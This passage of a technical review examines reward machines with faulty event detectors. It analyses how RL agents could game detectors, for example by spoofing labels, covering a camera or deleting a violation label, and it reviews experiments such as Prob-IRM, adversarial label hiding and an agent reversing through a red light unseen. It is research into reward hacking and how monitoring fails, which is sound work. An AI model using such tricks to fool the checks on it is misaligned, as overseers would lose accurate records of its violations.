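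A reward machine can be immune to narrower kinds of error. *Monitorability Over Unreliable Channels* proposes an algorithm that determines whether a finite automaton is immune to a given kind of error. The states and transitions of a reward machine form such an automaton, so a designer could run a similar check before training. The check would cover only the verdict and would not measure how much reward an agent could earn by choosing when the error occurs.

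The form of the task determines how often an agent has to fool the detector. Ferguson and colleagues discuss event sequences that settle a property for good. One coffee label proves "the agent collects coffee at some point", and one violation label disproves "the robot never enters the closed aisle", which no amount of good behaviour can prove. Suppose a detector reports an absent event 10% of the time and misses a real one 10% of the time, with independent errors. An agent that tries ten times to get a false coffee label succeeds at least once with probability 0.65. A robot that enters the aisle ten times escapes detection every time with a probability of one in ten billion. Even if it covers the camera and lowers the detection probability to 0.1 per entry, it escapes all ten times with probability 0.35.

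A designer can also calculate how much reward the machine gives if every label from now on is empty. In the warehouse, this is 10 from the approved state and 0 from the suspended state. In the coffee task, it is 0 from both. If empty labels earn reward, the agent can gain from anything that stops the labels, such as a covered lens or a crashed classifier. The designer could instead make the robot's reward depend on a positive event at every step, such as "the camera sees an empty aisle". The reward would then stop if the classifier crashed, but an obedient robot would lose reward whenever the classifier missed the event. The robot would also have a reason to spoof the event, which it could do by covering the lens if the classifier labels a black image as an empty aisle.

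Exits from low-reward states need similar care. By the formula above, a faked exit is worth more the longer the agent would have to wait for a real one. If the false detection rate is 1% per step, requiring the "cleared" label on two steps in a row reduces the probability of an accidental exit within 100 steps from 63% to about 1%. But if the detector reports a real clearance with probability 0.9 on each step, a clearance that lasts two steps now triggers the exit only 81% of the time. Requiring a second label also adds little protection against a robot that can fake the label for two steps.

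### Two training methods that amplify an error

Toro Icarte and colleagues' faster learning method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), trains on each label as if it had arrived in every machine state. In their experiments, CRM always outperformed ordinary learning on the product state space, so trainers have good reason to use it.

CRM can spread an error to machine states that the agent is not in. Suppose an agent that already has real coffee walks down from (4, 6) to (4, 5), and the detector falsely reports coffee again. The machine is already in u₁ and stays there, so the label does no harm under plain Q-learning. But CRM also trains the agent as if the machine had been in u₀, where the label would have moved it to u₁ with the office one move away.

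If the Q-values were correct beforehand, then at (4, 6) in u₀, going left for the coffee is worth 0.729 and going down is worth 0.590. The new estimate for going down is 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.5 on their grids, which moves the old value halfway to the new estimate, to 0.745. The next time the agent is at (4, 6) without coffee, it will go down and skip the coffee. If the detector is correct that time, the value falls to 0.668, and the agent goes back to fetching coffee.

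CRM replays correct labels too, so it does not raise the share of wrong ones. With tabular Q-learning, it still converges to the policy that is best according to the detector's labels. But it also makes the agent learn faster from a systematic error. If the detector reports coffee every time the agent enters (4, 5), an agent that has always fetched real coffee can learn the shortcut without trying it.

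The second method, potential-based reward shaping, helps an agent when rewards are rare. The trainer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward on each step. Over an episode, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(first state), provided terminal states have a potential of zero, because each later potential is added once and subtracted once. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

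Ng and colleagues proved this guarantee in 1999, and it applies to any reward the trainer shapes. If that reward comes from detected labels, shaping preserves the ranking of policies by the reward machine's return, and a policy that games the detector keeps its full advantage.

Shaping changes when the agent receives its reward. A designer might set Φ by hand to 0 in u₀ and 1 in u₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead compute the value of each machine state from the machine alone and set Φ to the negative of that value. At γ = 0.9, the values are 0.9 for u₀ and 1 for u₁. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the positive values, which its author found easier to interpret. The table gives the extra reward under each choice.

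| What happens | Set by hand (0 and 1) | Positive values (0.9 and 1) | Negative values (−0.9 and −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event in u₀ | 0 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Coffee label in u₀, true or false | +0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| No event in u₁ | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Office label in u₁ | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Broken decoration in u₀ | 0 | −0.90 | +0.90 |

With the potentials set by hand, a false coffee label gives a reward of 0.9 at once, so a learner can discover the error without first reaching the office. If the agent never gets there, the penalty of 0.1 per step eventually cancels the full 0.9. With the positive values, the false label gives no reward but spares the agent a penalty of 0.09. With the negative values, the false label gives the agent 0.09 less on that step than doing nothing would, and breaking a decoration gives it 0.9 immediately. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge the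 reward for breaking a decoration, which follows from giving all terminal states the same potential. Parac and colleagues base their shaping on a belief over machine states.

The cancellation fails if a time limit ends the episode and the trainer does not set the final potential to zero. With the potentials set by hand, an agent still in u₁ after ten steps keeps a shaping reward of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, for a coffee it never delivered. The hierarchical method of Toro Icarte and colleagues lacks the guarantee. It trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine and gives that policy a bonus, 1 in the grid experiments, when a label triggers the transition. The policy for getting coffee would therefore head for the nearest cell where the detector reports coffee, whether or not any coffee is there.

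### How far the comparison with Markov rewards holds

Markov rewards that come from sensors can also be gamed. The house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower gets the maximum reward on every step it stays there. With a maximum of 1 and γ = 0.9, this gives a discounted return of 10, slightly more than a permanent error in the warehouse machine gives. But the robot has to stay in the shower and cannot do anything else while it is there. Everitt and colleagues assume in part of their 2017 analysis that an agent can remain in any state, which they note is typically untrue outside toy problems. A reward machine can keep giving reward for an error after the agent has left the place where it occurred.

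Tampering can also have a lasting effect on a Markov reward. If the agent gets reward for each step on which a camera detects no violation, a piece of tape can produce wrong labels for as long as it covers the lens, even though the reward has no memory. Once someone removes the tape, the Markov reward is correct from the next step on, but a reward machine stays in the approved state until it receives a label that corrects it.

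A more basic objection is that the persistence cannot come from the reward being non-Markov, because Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every reward machine is a Markov reward over pairs of environment state and machine state. A wrong label's effect persists because the machine state is built up from past labels and never checked against the world.

When a sensor measures a lasting fact, a later reading can correct an earlier error. Suppose a scale on the robot checks for a cup on every step and, when there is none, wrongly reports a cup 1% of the time. A Markov reward for arriving at the office with a cup on the scale would wrongly reward a robot without a cup on 1% of its arrivals, however long the walk. A reward machine that moves to u₁ at the first report of a cup would wrongly reward that robot on 26% of arrivals after a 30-step walk, so the designer would do better here without the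 machine's memory.

Many events leave nothing to measure later. An hour after the robot has driven through the closed aisle, the aisle looks the same as before. A designer who wants the violation to affect the robot's reward during that hour needs a record of it, and any record that depends on a detector can be wrong.

Such a record can also help the overseer. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues, a Markov reward can take away at most 1 for a detected violation. That would not deter a robot that gains 2 from the violation, even if detection were certain. The robot loses 3.69 from the five-step suspension, so the suspension deters it if the camera is accurate enough. A Markov reward could also deter the robot if the designer were free to set large penalties, but only a reward with memory can enforce a rule such as "suspend the robot after its third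 warning".

Only some reward machines and detectors therefore have this weakness. One wrong label keeps increasing the agent's reward when it moves the machine to a state with a higher future reward and no dependable event moves it back. A designer can find such pairs of states by reading the machine. Whether an agent can produce the wrong label and avoid the event that would correct it depends on the detector and the environment, so the designer has to test for both abilities with an agent that would gain reward from the error.

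## Experiments that inject wrong labels, at random or on purpose

Researchers can measure how much an agent depends on its detector by corrupting the labels directly, either at random or as an adversary who wants the agent to fail, without waiting for the agent to discover the detector's faults. These experiments show how fragile the agent is when its labels are wrong, but they are weak evidence about gaming because the agent usually can't make an error more likely.

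### Why a 99% accurate sensor can be right only 65% of the time

Parac and colleagues give the agent one yes-or-no sensor for each event and describe each sensor by its sensitivity (true positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate).

Once the sensor has fired, the agent needs a different number, the probability that the event really happened. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(event | sensor fires) = sensitivity × prior / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)].

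The prior is the probability of the event before anyone looks at the sensor. In the worked example of Parac and colleagues, two of the 108 cells in OfficeWorld have a coffee machine, so the prior is 2/108. Even with the sensor's sensitivity and specificity both at 0.99, Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 0.65 that a reported coffee machine is really there.

This is because coffee is rare. Suppose the agent takes 10,800 steps, spread evenly over the grid. It spends 200 of them at a coffee machine, and the sensor fires on 198 of those. The sensor also fires wrongly on 106 of the other 10,600 steps, so 198 of its 304 firings, or 65%, are correct. The same calculation for the office, which has one cell, gives 48%. A silent coffee sensor is much more informative, since the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is then only 0.02%.

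Parac and colleagues estimate the priors from how often each event occurs in the environment, so the 65% figure suits an agent that visits everywhere equally often. For an agent that reaches a coffee machine on one step in ten, the true figure would be 92%. For an agent that never goes near one, it would be zero, because every firing would be false. With the fixed prior, the formula would still give 65% in both cases, so an agent that changes its route also changes the estimate's error.

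### How Prob-IRM learns from uncertain labels

Parać and colleagues use these probabilities in Prob-IRM, a method that learns the reward machine and the policy together. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version, which used the same sensor model but stored the policy's values in a table. The 2026 version trains a neural network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so it can also handle continuous positions and speeds.

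The first machine has only a loop on u₀, so it never accepts or rejects. As the agent acts, the method records the probability of every event at every step. When the episode ends, the environment truthfully reports whether the agent succeeded, failed permanently or had not finished.

Prob-IRM then turns each record into ten possible histories. At every step, it randomly includes or omits each event according to the event's probability. If the coffee had a probability of 0.65, six or seven of the ten histories will usually contain it. The others describe an agent that succeeded without coffee. The method deletes empty labels and immediate repeats, and uses the beginnings of finished histories as examples of unfinished ones.

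A program called ILASP searches for a machine that fits these examples. It uses inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that looks for logical rules instead of numerical weights. ILASP scores each candidate machine by the length of its rules plus a penalty for every example it classifies wrongly, and it chooses the machine with the lowest score. The penalty is larger for examples that are sampled more often. A rare history is more likely to contain a sensor error, and ILASP can ignore it for a small penalty instead of adding a state to explain it.

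Rare histories can also be genuine. A trained policy keeps to a few good routes, so examples of other routes become scarce and ILASP might drop the transitions those routes need. To prevent this, Prob-IRM generates more examples from its current machine and gives them a quarter of the usual weight.

As it acts, the agent tracks a belief over machine states, which starts almost entirely on u₀. Each new set of event probabilities moves some of the belief along the machine's transitions. After the coffee sensor fires in the worked example, the belief is 0.35 on u₀ and 0.65 on u₁. The policy receives this belief and the agent's position.

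At the end of each episode, Prob-IRM computes an error, defined as −log of the probability that the belief assigned to the true outcome. When the average error since the last update exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of 55% for the true outcome, the method runs ILASP again. The new machine replaces the old one only if it has a better score. After relearning, the policy starts again from scratch.

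### Which reward trains the policy

Parac and colleagues define the true reward as 1 for success, −1 for permanent failure and 0 otherwise. Their training algorithm does not give this reward to the policy. It stores a reward calculated from the belief b:

reward = [change in b(accepting)] − [change in b(rejecting)].

Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel when these rewards are summed over an episode. Because both beliefs start close to zero, the sum is roughly the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. The policy therefore learns to end episodes with sensor readings that suggest success.

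If a coffee sensor's detections are right 80% of the time and an office sensor makes no errors, a real delivery raises the belief in success to 0.8 and gives a reward of 0.8. An agent that goes to the office after a false coffee detection also gets 0.8, because the belief depends only on the sensor readings. Using probabilities reduces the reward for a doubtful label by the same amount whether the label is true or false.

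The true outcome affects when the episode ends, and this can leave the honest agent with less reward. With the 99% sensors of the worked example, if the coffee sensor fires and then the office sensor fires, the belief in success is 0.65 × 0.48, or 0.31. If the coffee was real, the environment ends the episode at that point and the agent has earned 0.31. If the coffee was a false detection, the episode continues. The agent can stay in the office while the office sensor fires again, and because the update counts each repeated reading as new evidence, the belief rises to 0.48 and then to 0.56. Prob-IRM ends an episode once the belief in the two final states reaches 0.5, so the agent earns a total of 0.56 for the false delivery. These figures follow from the published formulas, before any shaping. Parac and colleagues do not report an agent that behaved this way.

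The shaping reward uses the belief too. Each machine state has a potential equal to the number of states minus the shortest distance to the accepting state, and a belief's potential is the average over its states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose u₀ has a potential of 2 and u₁ a potential of 3. When the coffee sensor fires and moves 0.65 of the belief from u₀ to u₁, the agent immediately receives about 0.62 at γ = 0.99, with or without real coffee. In the paper's own coffee machine, the firing brings no bonus because both states have a potential of 3, since a label with coffee and office together would lead straight to success.

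In the same example, the accepting state has a potential of 4, whereas a potential of zero would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. If the code follows the formula, an agent that reaches full belief in success after 20 steps keeps a shaping reward of 4 × 0.99²⁰, or 3.27, on top of a reward of at most 1. This would then further increase the incentive to end with a high belief in success, whether or not that belief is true.

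### What Prob-IRM achieved under noise

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three tasks in OfficeWorld and three in WaterWorld. In WaterWorld, the agent is a ball that moves among twelve coloured balls and must touch certain colours in order. The OfficeWorld runs used five sets of ten random maps, and the WaterWorld runs used five random seeds.

They describe the noise by "sensor confidence", with levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and equate 0.8 with a 20% error rate. But they set sensitivity and specificity so that confidence is the probability that the event occurred, given that the sensor detected it. With a prior of 2/108, a confidence of 0.8 requires sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%, which is one error in 213 steps. The noise per step is therefore much milder than 20% suggests. In the main experiments, it affects only the sensor for the first event the task requires, or both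 the coffee and mail sensors when the agent may collect these in either order.

Three other approaches served as baselines. The first used a handwritten, correct machine with the same kind of belief. The second, ISA, is an earlier method that learns a machine but treats every sensor reading as correct. The third, a recurrent policy, has no machine and keeps its memory in a neural network.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent policy |
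|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | solves it at all noise levels | good without noise, much worse with it | does not reach the goal consistently |
| Coffee and mail, then office | solves it at all noise levels | good without noise, worse still with it | fails |
| Visit A, B, C and D | solves it at 1.0 and 0.9, weaker at 0.8 | good without noise, fails with it | fails |
| Red, green, blue | solves it at all noise levels | good without noise, much worse with it | learns much more slowly |
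| Red before green, blue at any time | solves it at all noise levels | worse with noise | slower, but solves it |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | solves it at all noise levels | fails even without noise | makes no progress |

Prob-IRM came close to the handwritten machine in most of these tests, though it took longer in OfficeWorld because it first had to learn a machine. The drop on the four-location task at 0.8 came from one difficult seed. ISA failed on the last task because its search for a machine ran out of time, not because of noise.

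The comparison with ISA is the clearest evidence of fragility. The two methods learn machines in a similar way, and ISA does well on five of the six tasks when the labels are correct, but a small rate of error on one or two sensors spoils its results. ISA relies on the raw readings both when it learns its machine and when it acts, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from each use.

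Longer tasks were harder for Prob-IRM as well. At a confidence of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, but their performance began to decline at four and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of a successful history without an error falls exponentially with the length of the task, so ILASP has fewer clean examples to learn from. ILASP's search also took up more of the training time. For the four-location task at 0.8, it took 27% on average and 75% in the worst run, compared with less than 1% for the coffee task.

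Unexpectedly, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine when the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy. In the handwritten machine, every step adds a little false belief that the agent has collected coffee and reached the office, and this belief builds up until it ends the episode too early. It built up more slowly in the machine that ILASP learned. A machine that describes the task correctly is therefore not always the best one to use with a faulty detector.

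Parac and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative to the belief, in which the agent treats an event as real if its probability exceeds a threshold. At a confidence of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, so the method could not learn a machine.

### Whether the agent could have exploited the noise

In these experiments, the simulator draws each sensor error at random, wherever the agent is, so the agent can only wait for an error, not look for a place where the coffee sensor is usually wrong. The coffee sensor fires falsely once in 213 steps on average. If the agent waits next to the office for a false firing, it keeps 32% of the eventual reward at γ = 0.99, the discount factor used in training. Delivering real coffee in ten moves keeps 91%, which is much better. If the sensor fired falsely on one step in ten, the average wait would be about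 as long as the trip.

Only one test used errors that an agent might have been able to seek out. Parac and colleagues replaced the random sensors with linear classifiers, whose errors stay in the same places. They trained the classifiers on observations and labels from 1,000 episodes of random behaviour. The average F1 score, which combines misses and false detections and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail, with 0.72 for the office.

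With these classifiers, neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten machine reached the best performance, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse than the handwritten machine. The agents may have lost track of the task, or the policies may have learned to visit cells where the classifiers wrongly detected success. Parac and colleagues do not separate these explanations. They report the return of each episode without the shaping reward, but do not specify whether this is the true return or the one based on the belief, and a test for gaming would need both.

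### What the method assumes

Prob-IRM assumes that sensor errors are independent, which a designer may not be able to ensure. The method calculates the probability of each event from that event's sensor alone, then multiplies the results to get the probability of a whole label. If glare makes a camera miss a pedestrian and misread a traffic light at the same time, this calculation underestimates how likely the combined error is. The belief update also treats readings from successive steps as independent evidence, and Parac and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate the belief when the agent stays in one place.

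The second assumption is that the end of the task is known with certainty. Parac and colleagues suggest that a supervisor, such as a person, could judge whether the agent has succeeded. The method takes this judgment as true and uses it to end the episode, classify the examples for ILASP and determine the error that triggers relearning. If agents regularly reached a high belief in success without succeeding, the average error would rise and Prob-IRM would search for another reward machine.

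That is a useful check, but it comes only once per episode and covers only the outcome. If the supervisor sees only the result, it cannot correct a false report about how the agent reached its goal. It also leads the method to change the machine rather than the faulty sensor. A supervisor who can always recognise success could reward the agent directly at the end, which would remove the policy's incentive to produce a false success. The detector would then be needed only for intermediate rewards and for memory.

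The assumption fails altogether for tasks that never end or whose success nobody can verify. The warehouse robot's job, for example, has no end point at which someone reports whether the robot entered the closed aisle.

ILASP's bias toward short machines can also drop a required event from the learned machine. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, every successful history contains coffee, and a machine that requires only the office fits all of them. Parac and colleagues point out that their method would learn this shorter machine. It is harmless as long as the building stays the same, but if someone opened a second door that let the agent avoid the coffee machine, the learned machine would accept a visit to the office without coffee, even with perfect sensors.

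Other methods try to improve the detector instead. According to Parac and colleagues, *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that starts from an uncertain labelling function and updates its estimate as the agent explores. The method converts uncertain labels to yes or no with a threshold, and restarts learning the machine when its estimate of the labels has changed too much. The update depends on repeated visits to the same state, which makes the method hard to apply to continuous environments. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili and colleagues (2024) learn the labelling function itself through interaction with the environment. Both approaches could in principle reduce errors that Prob-IRM takes as given. But a detector that learns from the agent's experience can learn little about places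 the agent avoids.

### Random swaps in a student experiment

Andro Erdelez, in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen on the effects of noisy labelling functions, designed a test of the standard reward machine algorithms with much higher noise, at levels from 0 to 90% in steps of ten. The noise level is the probability that the program replaces an event the agent triggers with one drawn at random from all the events in the environment. The draw can return the original event, so in OfficeWorld, which has eight events, a noise level of 90% changes about 79% of triggered events.

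The thesis compares ordinary Q-learning on the product state space with counterfactual experiences and the hierarchical method, and adds automated reward shaping to them. It uses OfficeWorld and a new grid, "Mordor world", in which the agent can destroy a ring in a volcano or free a companion from prison while avoiding orcs. Mordor world gives the agent more choice about the order of its tasks.

This noise is quite different from that of Parac and colleagues. False events occur only in marked cells, but any marked cell can produce any event. At a noise level of 50%, a visit to the mail room has a one in sixteen chance of producing a coffee label. An agent could step in and out of a nearby marked cell until the event it needs appears, which might be quicker than walking to the right cell. A fall in performance under this design could therefore come from confusion or from this shortcut, and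 only comparing the reward with the true events would distinguish the two.

### Hiding events from a trained agent

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis by Prob-IRM co-author Lorenzo Nodari, studies attacks by an outsider who wants a trained agent to fail. The attacker can change labels between the detector and the agent but cannot interfere with the agent's training, and in most of the tests knows nothing about the agent's internal workings.

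Nodari considers two kinds of interference. The outsider can replace a label with arbitrary events, which could move the machine to many different states, but this requires knowing which false event would do harm and when. The outsider can also hide real events. The thesis concentrates on hiding because it is simpler and only stops the machine from advancing.

The experiments use three small worlds that share a map of three rooms and a hallway. In Cookie World, a larger version of the thesis's button-and-cookie example, the cookie can appear in either of two rooms. In Keys World, the agent must fetch two keys, one at a time, to open two doors. In Symbol World, it reads an instruction in one room and collects the matching symbol in another. The agent sees only the room it is in, so it relies on the machine state to remember what it found elsewhere. Each action has a 10% chance of a random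 outcome.

Nodari trained ten agents per world with reward shaping and ten without, all with handwritten machines. Each then ran 1,000 test episodes of up to 500 steps. With correct labels, every agent used in the tests succeeded every time. Only one of the ten Keys World agents trained without shaping had learned a sound policy, so all results for that group come from that one agent. The table gives the failure rates of the agents trained with shaping, for random interference with 10% and 50% of the labels.

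| World | Random events, 10% | Random events, 50% | Hidden events, 10% | Hidden events, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 15.0% | 50.5% | 1.6% | 11.9% |
| Keys World | 17.5% | 79.2% | 10.3% | 63.6% |
| Symbol World | 0.9% | 7.2% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

False events did more damage than missing ones in all three worlds. If an event lasts for several steps, the agent can recover from a miss as soon as it gets a correct label. A false event can cause a state change in the machine that later correct labels do not undo.

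The clearest example of this is Symbol World. Its agents resisted most of the noise, but whenever random events made them fail, it was because they had collected the wrong symbol, not because they had run out of time. Nodari infers that the machine had received a false instruction at the one moment when it could take effect. The agent then pursued the wrong symbol about as quickly as it would have pursued the right one, and later noise made no difference.

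For targeted hiding, the outsider watches the labels and then picks one to suppress, preferring labels that appear early and in most episodes. Without shaping, Cookie World agents failed in 80% of episodes when the outsider hid every instance of the chosen label, and in 70% when the outsider hid only its first unbroken run. The single Keys World agent failed every time. Symbol World agents, which random hiding had not affected, failed in about 70% of episodes when the outsider hid every instance.

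To cause these losses, the outsider altered 89% of all labels in the first Cookie World case, 74% in the second and 100% in Keys World. Random hiding never altered more than 50%, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing a target. The outsider's shares are high partly because of the damage itself. It hid the label for an empty room, and the Keys World agent apparently never left the hallway where it started, so the outsider hid that label on all 500 steps.

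Training with shaping made the agents more robust to targeted hiding, although it had made little difference to failure rates under random noise. In Cookie World, hiding every instance caused failure in only about 20% of episodes, and the other timings never caused failure in more than 2%. In Symbol World, the highest failure rate was about 48%. Nodari suggests that shaping may shorten the time during which an attack can succeed, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

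In another variant, the outsider also knows the machine's current state and hides a label only if it would trigger a chosen transition. The outsider aims to make the machine's state stop matching the true state of the world while hiding fewer labels, since many of those hidden in the simpler attack would not have moved the machine anyway.

An agent could use the same operation for its own benefit. The warehouse robot that deletes a violation label also blocks only one transition, from approved to suspended. But Nodari's agents had finished training before the interference began, so they could not learn to exploit it, and the hidden events were ones they needed to complete their tasks. The thesis also assumes that the outsider has access to the labels, whereas an agent would first have to find a way to suppress one.

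## Experiments in which agents act on an uncertain machine state

Unlike Nodari's agents, Li and colleagues' agents learned while their detector was making errors, and some settled into behaviour that looks a lot like gaming. One drove backwards through a junction and could not see the traffic light. Another kept digging in the same spot, and its confidence that it had found gold rose each time.

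### A hidden machine state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation o that depends on the state s, but it does not see s itself. It must choose its actions based on its history h, which consists of all its observations and actions so far.

Li and colleagues prove that a reward machine with an unreliable detector is a problem of this kind. The hidden state is the pair (s, u) of environment state and true machine state, and the observations are those of the original environment. An earlier workshop version, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), framed the problem the same way.

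The detector is not part of this POMDP. It computes its output from the agent's history, so the output adds no information to that history. Replacing the detector therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, and a good detector only makes that policy easier to learn.

The true labels can matter more. If the agent observes the full environment state, they also follow from its history, so seeing them would not change the best policy. Otherwise, they can give the agent new information. In the proof's example, the environment is in one of two states that look identical but call for different actions. An agent without the labels has to guess and earns half the possible reward on average, while an agent that sees them knows the right action after one step.

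### Three ways to track the machine state

Li and colleagues split the agent into an estimator of the machine state and a policy that receives the estimate along with the history. They compare three versions of the estimator.

The simplest method, Naive, updates the machine's state using the detector's best guess at each label. It does not track uncertainty, and a wrong guess carries over into every later estimate.

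Independent belief updating (IBU) uses a detector that gives a probability for each possible label. It keeps a belief b over machine states, which starts entirely on u₀, and updates it at each step:

bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) · M(σ | hₜ), summed over every machine state u′ and label σ for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.

Here M(σ | hₜ) is the probability that the detector assigns to label σ. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching u. It multiplies the probabilities of successive labels as if the labels were independent.

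Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, without using the labels. The predictor can be a recurrent neural network trained on histories whose true machine state is known. The workshop version called this approach Reward Machine State Modelling.

The correct output for all three methods is Pr(uₜ | hₜ), the probability of each machine state given everything the agent has observed and done. Li and colleagues call a tracking method consistent if, with some ideal detector, it would produce this output for every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full state, because an ideal detector could then output the true labels. Under partial observation, only TDM is guaranteed to be consistent.

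Two counterexamples show why the others fail. Suppose an event either holds on every step or never holds, with equal probability, and the agent's observations reveal nothing. The correct belief that the event holds is 50%, which a best guess cannot express. Now suppose a later observation reveals that the event never held. The correct belief that the machine has moved drops to zero, but IBU has already moved half of its belief to the next machine state. IBU cannot revise that earlier update, because it only moves belief forward along the machine's transitions. If no transition leads back, that half stays there whatever the detector outputs.

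### Why a second look adds nothing

In the Gold Mining task, a robot on a small grid has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot cannot reliably tell them apart, so its detector gives each of the six cells a probability of containing gold.

One of these probabilities is 0.3. After one dig at that location, IBU correctly puts 0.3 of its belief on "has gold". After a second dig there, it applies the 30% chance again to the remaining 0.7, which raises the belief to 0.51. After k digs, the belief is 1 − 0.7^k.

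| Digs at the same cell | IBU's belief that the robot has gold | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The cell either contains gold or does not, so every dig there has the same result. Li and colleagues say that rounding the detector's probabilities to yes or no produces only one mistake, at a pyrite cell rated 0.6. The cell rated 0.3 must therefore be the other pyrite cell, and after ten digs there the robot is 97% sure it has found gold, although the cell contains none.

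The error comes from counting the same estimate ten times, though the detector's estimate of 0.3 may itself be reasonable. On a small grid, the tracker can avoid this by updating its belief only on the first dig at each cell, which is how the experiment implements TDM for this task. That fix does not carry over to camera images, where the tracker would have to identify which of many similar views show the same fact.

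### What the agents learned to do

Li and colleagues trained agents with each method on Gold Mining and on three larger tasks. In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and then returns home, earning a reward of 1 for each stage. If it ran a red light on the way, it receives a penalty when it gets home. Its camera faces forward, so it does not see the light if it reverses into the junction.

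In Kitchen, the agent starts in the foyer of a house and gets a reward of 1 for leaving once the dishes, the stove and the rubbish are taken care of. Each chore starts out done with probability 1/3, but the agent cannot check without entering the kitchen. It gets a reward of -0.05 for opening the kitchen door and for each chore it does.

| Task | Best guess (Naive) | Independent updating (IBU) | Whole history (TDM) |
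|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | digs at a nearby pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs at several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |

The agent reverses because the tracker rounds probabilities to a single best guess. When the agent enters the junction backwards, the light is usually less than 50% likely to be red, so the best guess is always "no violation". If the light was red, the agent still receives the penalty at home, but the tracked machine state is the same after a careful crossing and a reckless one. A learner that relies on this state will attribute the penalty equally to both kinds of crossing, and reversing is faster. The policy also receives the history,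 so it could learn the difference. But the training code passes learning signals back through only four steps of the network's memory, which probably makes it hard to trace a penalty much later in the trip to the junction.

In Kitchen, the same rounding happens to help. Each chore is only 33% likely to be done already, so the agent's best guess is that none are done, and it goes in to do them. Rounding treats any event with a probability below one half as not having happened, which is harmless here because the unlikely event is a success, but would be dangerous if it were a violation.

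IBU has the opposite pattern. It handles the junction well because a single crossing raises the belief in a violation by the right amount. In the foyer, however, it treats each step as a new 1-in-3 chance that a chore is done, so after t steps its belief that any given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)^t. If the detector treats the chores as independent of one another, the belief that all three are done reaches 95% after ten steps of waiting, while the true probability stays at 1 in 27, or about 4%.

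Li and colleagues explain that the agent then has no incentive to enter the kitchen, but this describes the agent's belief better than its actual reward. Cleaning the house earns 1 and carries an average penalty of 0.15, whereas leaving at once earns 1 in only one episode in 27. So the agent still has an incentive to clean, but fails to learn it.

In the fourth task, Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. The detectors are least certain when the car is near the distance at which it counts as touching a pillar. All three methods learned to do the task well, even though Naive and IBU tracked the machine state poorly on test trajectories. Li and colleagues suggest that the trained agents drive closer to the pillar, where they are clearly touching it. An agent that can choose its detector's inputs can therefore also use that freedom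 to make the detector more accurate, if accuracy helps it earn reward.

### Learning, accuracy and the GPT-4o test

For the three larger tasks, Li and colleagues trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels. They compared the three methods with an "oracle" agent, which receives the true labels, and with an agent that has a general-purpose memory but no reward machine. The results are averages over eight runs.

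TDM learned about as fast as the oracle and reached a similar final return on every task. The memory-only agent made little progress on any of them. This comparison is strong evidence that the machine's structure helps even when the labels are uncertain. Naive and IBU did well on some tasks and badly on others, in line with the behaviours described above.

In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the detectors kept training on data from the agent's own behaviour. They had practically unlimited data about the situations the agent sought out, so the failures there do not come from an outdated or undertrained detector. The agent's observations do not include the colour of an unseen light, and more training data cannot change that.

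A second test measured how well each method tracks the machine state on 100 recorded episodes. The score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true machine state, averaged over all steps. A perfect tracker scores 0, and one that always gives the true state a probability of 50% scores −0.69. A method that commits to a single best guess would score minus infinity whenever it was wrong, so Li and colleagues set a floor of ln 0.01, or about −4.6. TDM was the most accurate on every task. But the episodes came from a random policy, so the scores do not measure accuracy along the routes that a trained agent prefers.

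The last test replaced the trained Traffic Light detector with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without further training. Li and colleagues gave it a picture of the grid and asked for the colour of the agent's cell. With Naive and IBU, it was nearly as good as the custom detector and much better than an untrained network. This kind of question does not suit TDM, which needs a model that predicts the state of one particular machine. The researchers measured only tracking accuracy and did not train an agent with GPT-4o as its detector. The test therefore shows that a general model can label typical scenes, but not how accurate its labels would be with an agent that benefits from its mistakes.

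### Whether this is gaming

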